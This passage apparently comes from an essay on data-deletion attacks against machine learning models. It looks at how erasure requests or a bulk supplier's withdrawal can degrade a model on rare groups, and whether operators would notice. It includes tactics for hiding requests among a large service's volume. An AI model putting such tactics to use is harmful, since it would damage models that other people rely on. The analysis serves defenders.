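A delay before retraining protects common groups much better than rare ones, because new records replace the deleted ones faster. If ten records are deleted three months before retraining and four similar records arrive each month, the new model has two more such records than the old one, and the attack fails before it can take effect. If a similar record arrives only once every six months, the new model is still 9.5 records short on average, and the gap takes five years to close. Both examples assume that new records are as useful as the deleted ones.

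Other people's data is also deleted during the same period, and Jasiorski and colleagues noted that this might spoil the attack. This seems more likely with approximate unlearning, where every request changes the parameters and one change can offset another. If the operator retrains from scratch, the new model is trained without the attacker's chosen points, however many other points are also deleted.

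The EDPB suggests that developers could leave a reasonable time between collecting data and training on it, so that people can exercise their rights first. Deletions during that time can still harm the model by removing data it would have learned from, but the attacker has to choose which deletions to request before there is a model to study, and the developer can look for replacement data before training begins.

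The company that trains a model may not be the one that runs it, and Liu and colleagues treat these as separate roles in their survey of attacks on unlearning. A developer might retrain its model while a customer continues to use the old version. The EDPB notes that a developer that processed data unlawfully may have to notify the organisation using its model about an erasure. But notifying a customer doesn't update the customer's copy, and a model that anyone can download may have many copies.

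### Whether anyone notices

Operators who watch only overall accuracy could miss a narrow attack. Overall accuracy didn't change when De Min and colleagues' model got worse at classifying blond men. Operators have to know which groups to check, and a single targeted input may not belong to any of them.

The requests may be easier to notice. Most organisations in the EDPB's survey had received no erasure requests in the previous two years, and about 70% received fewer than ten a year. Over half of them were public bodies, which may receive fewer requests than companies with many customers. Receiving 50 requests in a month would be highly unusual for such organisations. Ma and colleagues similarly note that an earlier attack, which needed 2,000 samples from one CIFAR-10 class, could alert the model's owner because it involved so many requests.

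Malicious requests are harder to notice at a large service. OpenAI received 751,976 deletion requests in 2024, about 2,050 a day, and completed 98% of them in whole or in part. These were requests to delete personal data in general, so the figure isn't a count of changes to trained models. At that rate, 100 extra requests spread over a month would add less than 0.2% to the month's total.

An operator must also keep track of requests to notice an unusual number of them. Seventeen authorities in the EDPB's survey had concerns about missing or incomplete procedures for handling erasure, and some organisations couldn't say how many requests they had refused. An operator that notices a surge may still have to grant valid requests, because odd timing alone doesn't prove abuse. It could then add similar examples from other people, as in the healing method, if it can find any.

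Some of these conditions make others less likely. An attacker can hide requests among thousands of others at a large service, but such a service usually has more data to replace what is removed and more reason to use filters instead of retraining. A small organisation is more likely to retrain on its current records and to have groups with few members, but it would probably notice a burst of requests. The best opportunity for a small attacker may be a service that has many users, retrains routinely and gets most of its data about a rare group from a few people.

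### A supplier that withdraws its data

A company that supplies training data in bulk is in a much stronger position than a lone attacker. It knows what it supplied, needs no fake accounts, and can withdraw everything at once. Suppose a hospital group provides 2,000 of the 100,000 scans used to train a diagnostic model, including 900 of the 1,000 that show a rare disease. Withdrawing all 2,000 removes 2% of the training set but 90% of the examples of that disease. Deleting 2,000 scans at random would remove about 20 of those examples.

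The supplier can do this damage without calculating influence scores, as long as it knows that few others have similar data. This resembles a data strike, except that one organisation can decide alone, without persuading thousands of people. Whether it is also an attack depends on the supplier's motive, although leaving over price harms the model as much as leaving to help a competitor.

Article 17 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation gives the right to erasure to the people the data describe, so a supplier can't use it to withdraw their records on its own behalf. Under Article 28, a firm that processes personal data for an organisation must delete or return all of it when the service ends, whichever the organisation chooses, unless the law requires the firm to keep it. This would apply if the hospital group had hired a firm to analyse scans on its instructions. If the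 firm used the scans to build its own product, the hospital group's power to withdraw them would probably depend on their contract, including whether it covers models already trained on the data.

A large withdrawal of data is impossible to hide from the model's operator. The operator knows who left, what data they supplied and roughly which predictions will suffer. It may negotiate, buy similar data elsewhere or stop using the model for the affected cases. But a data supplier needs secrecy much less than a lone attacker does, because the operator may foresee the harm and still have nobody else to buy the data from.
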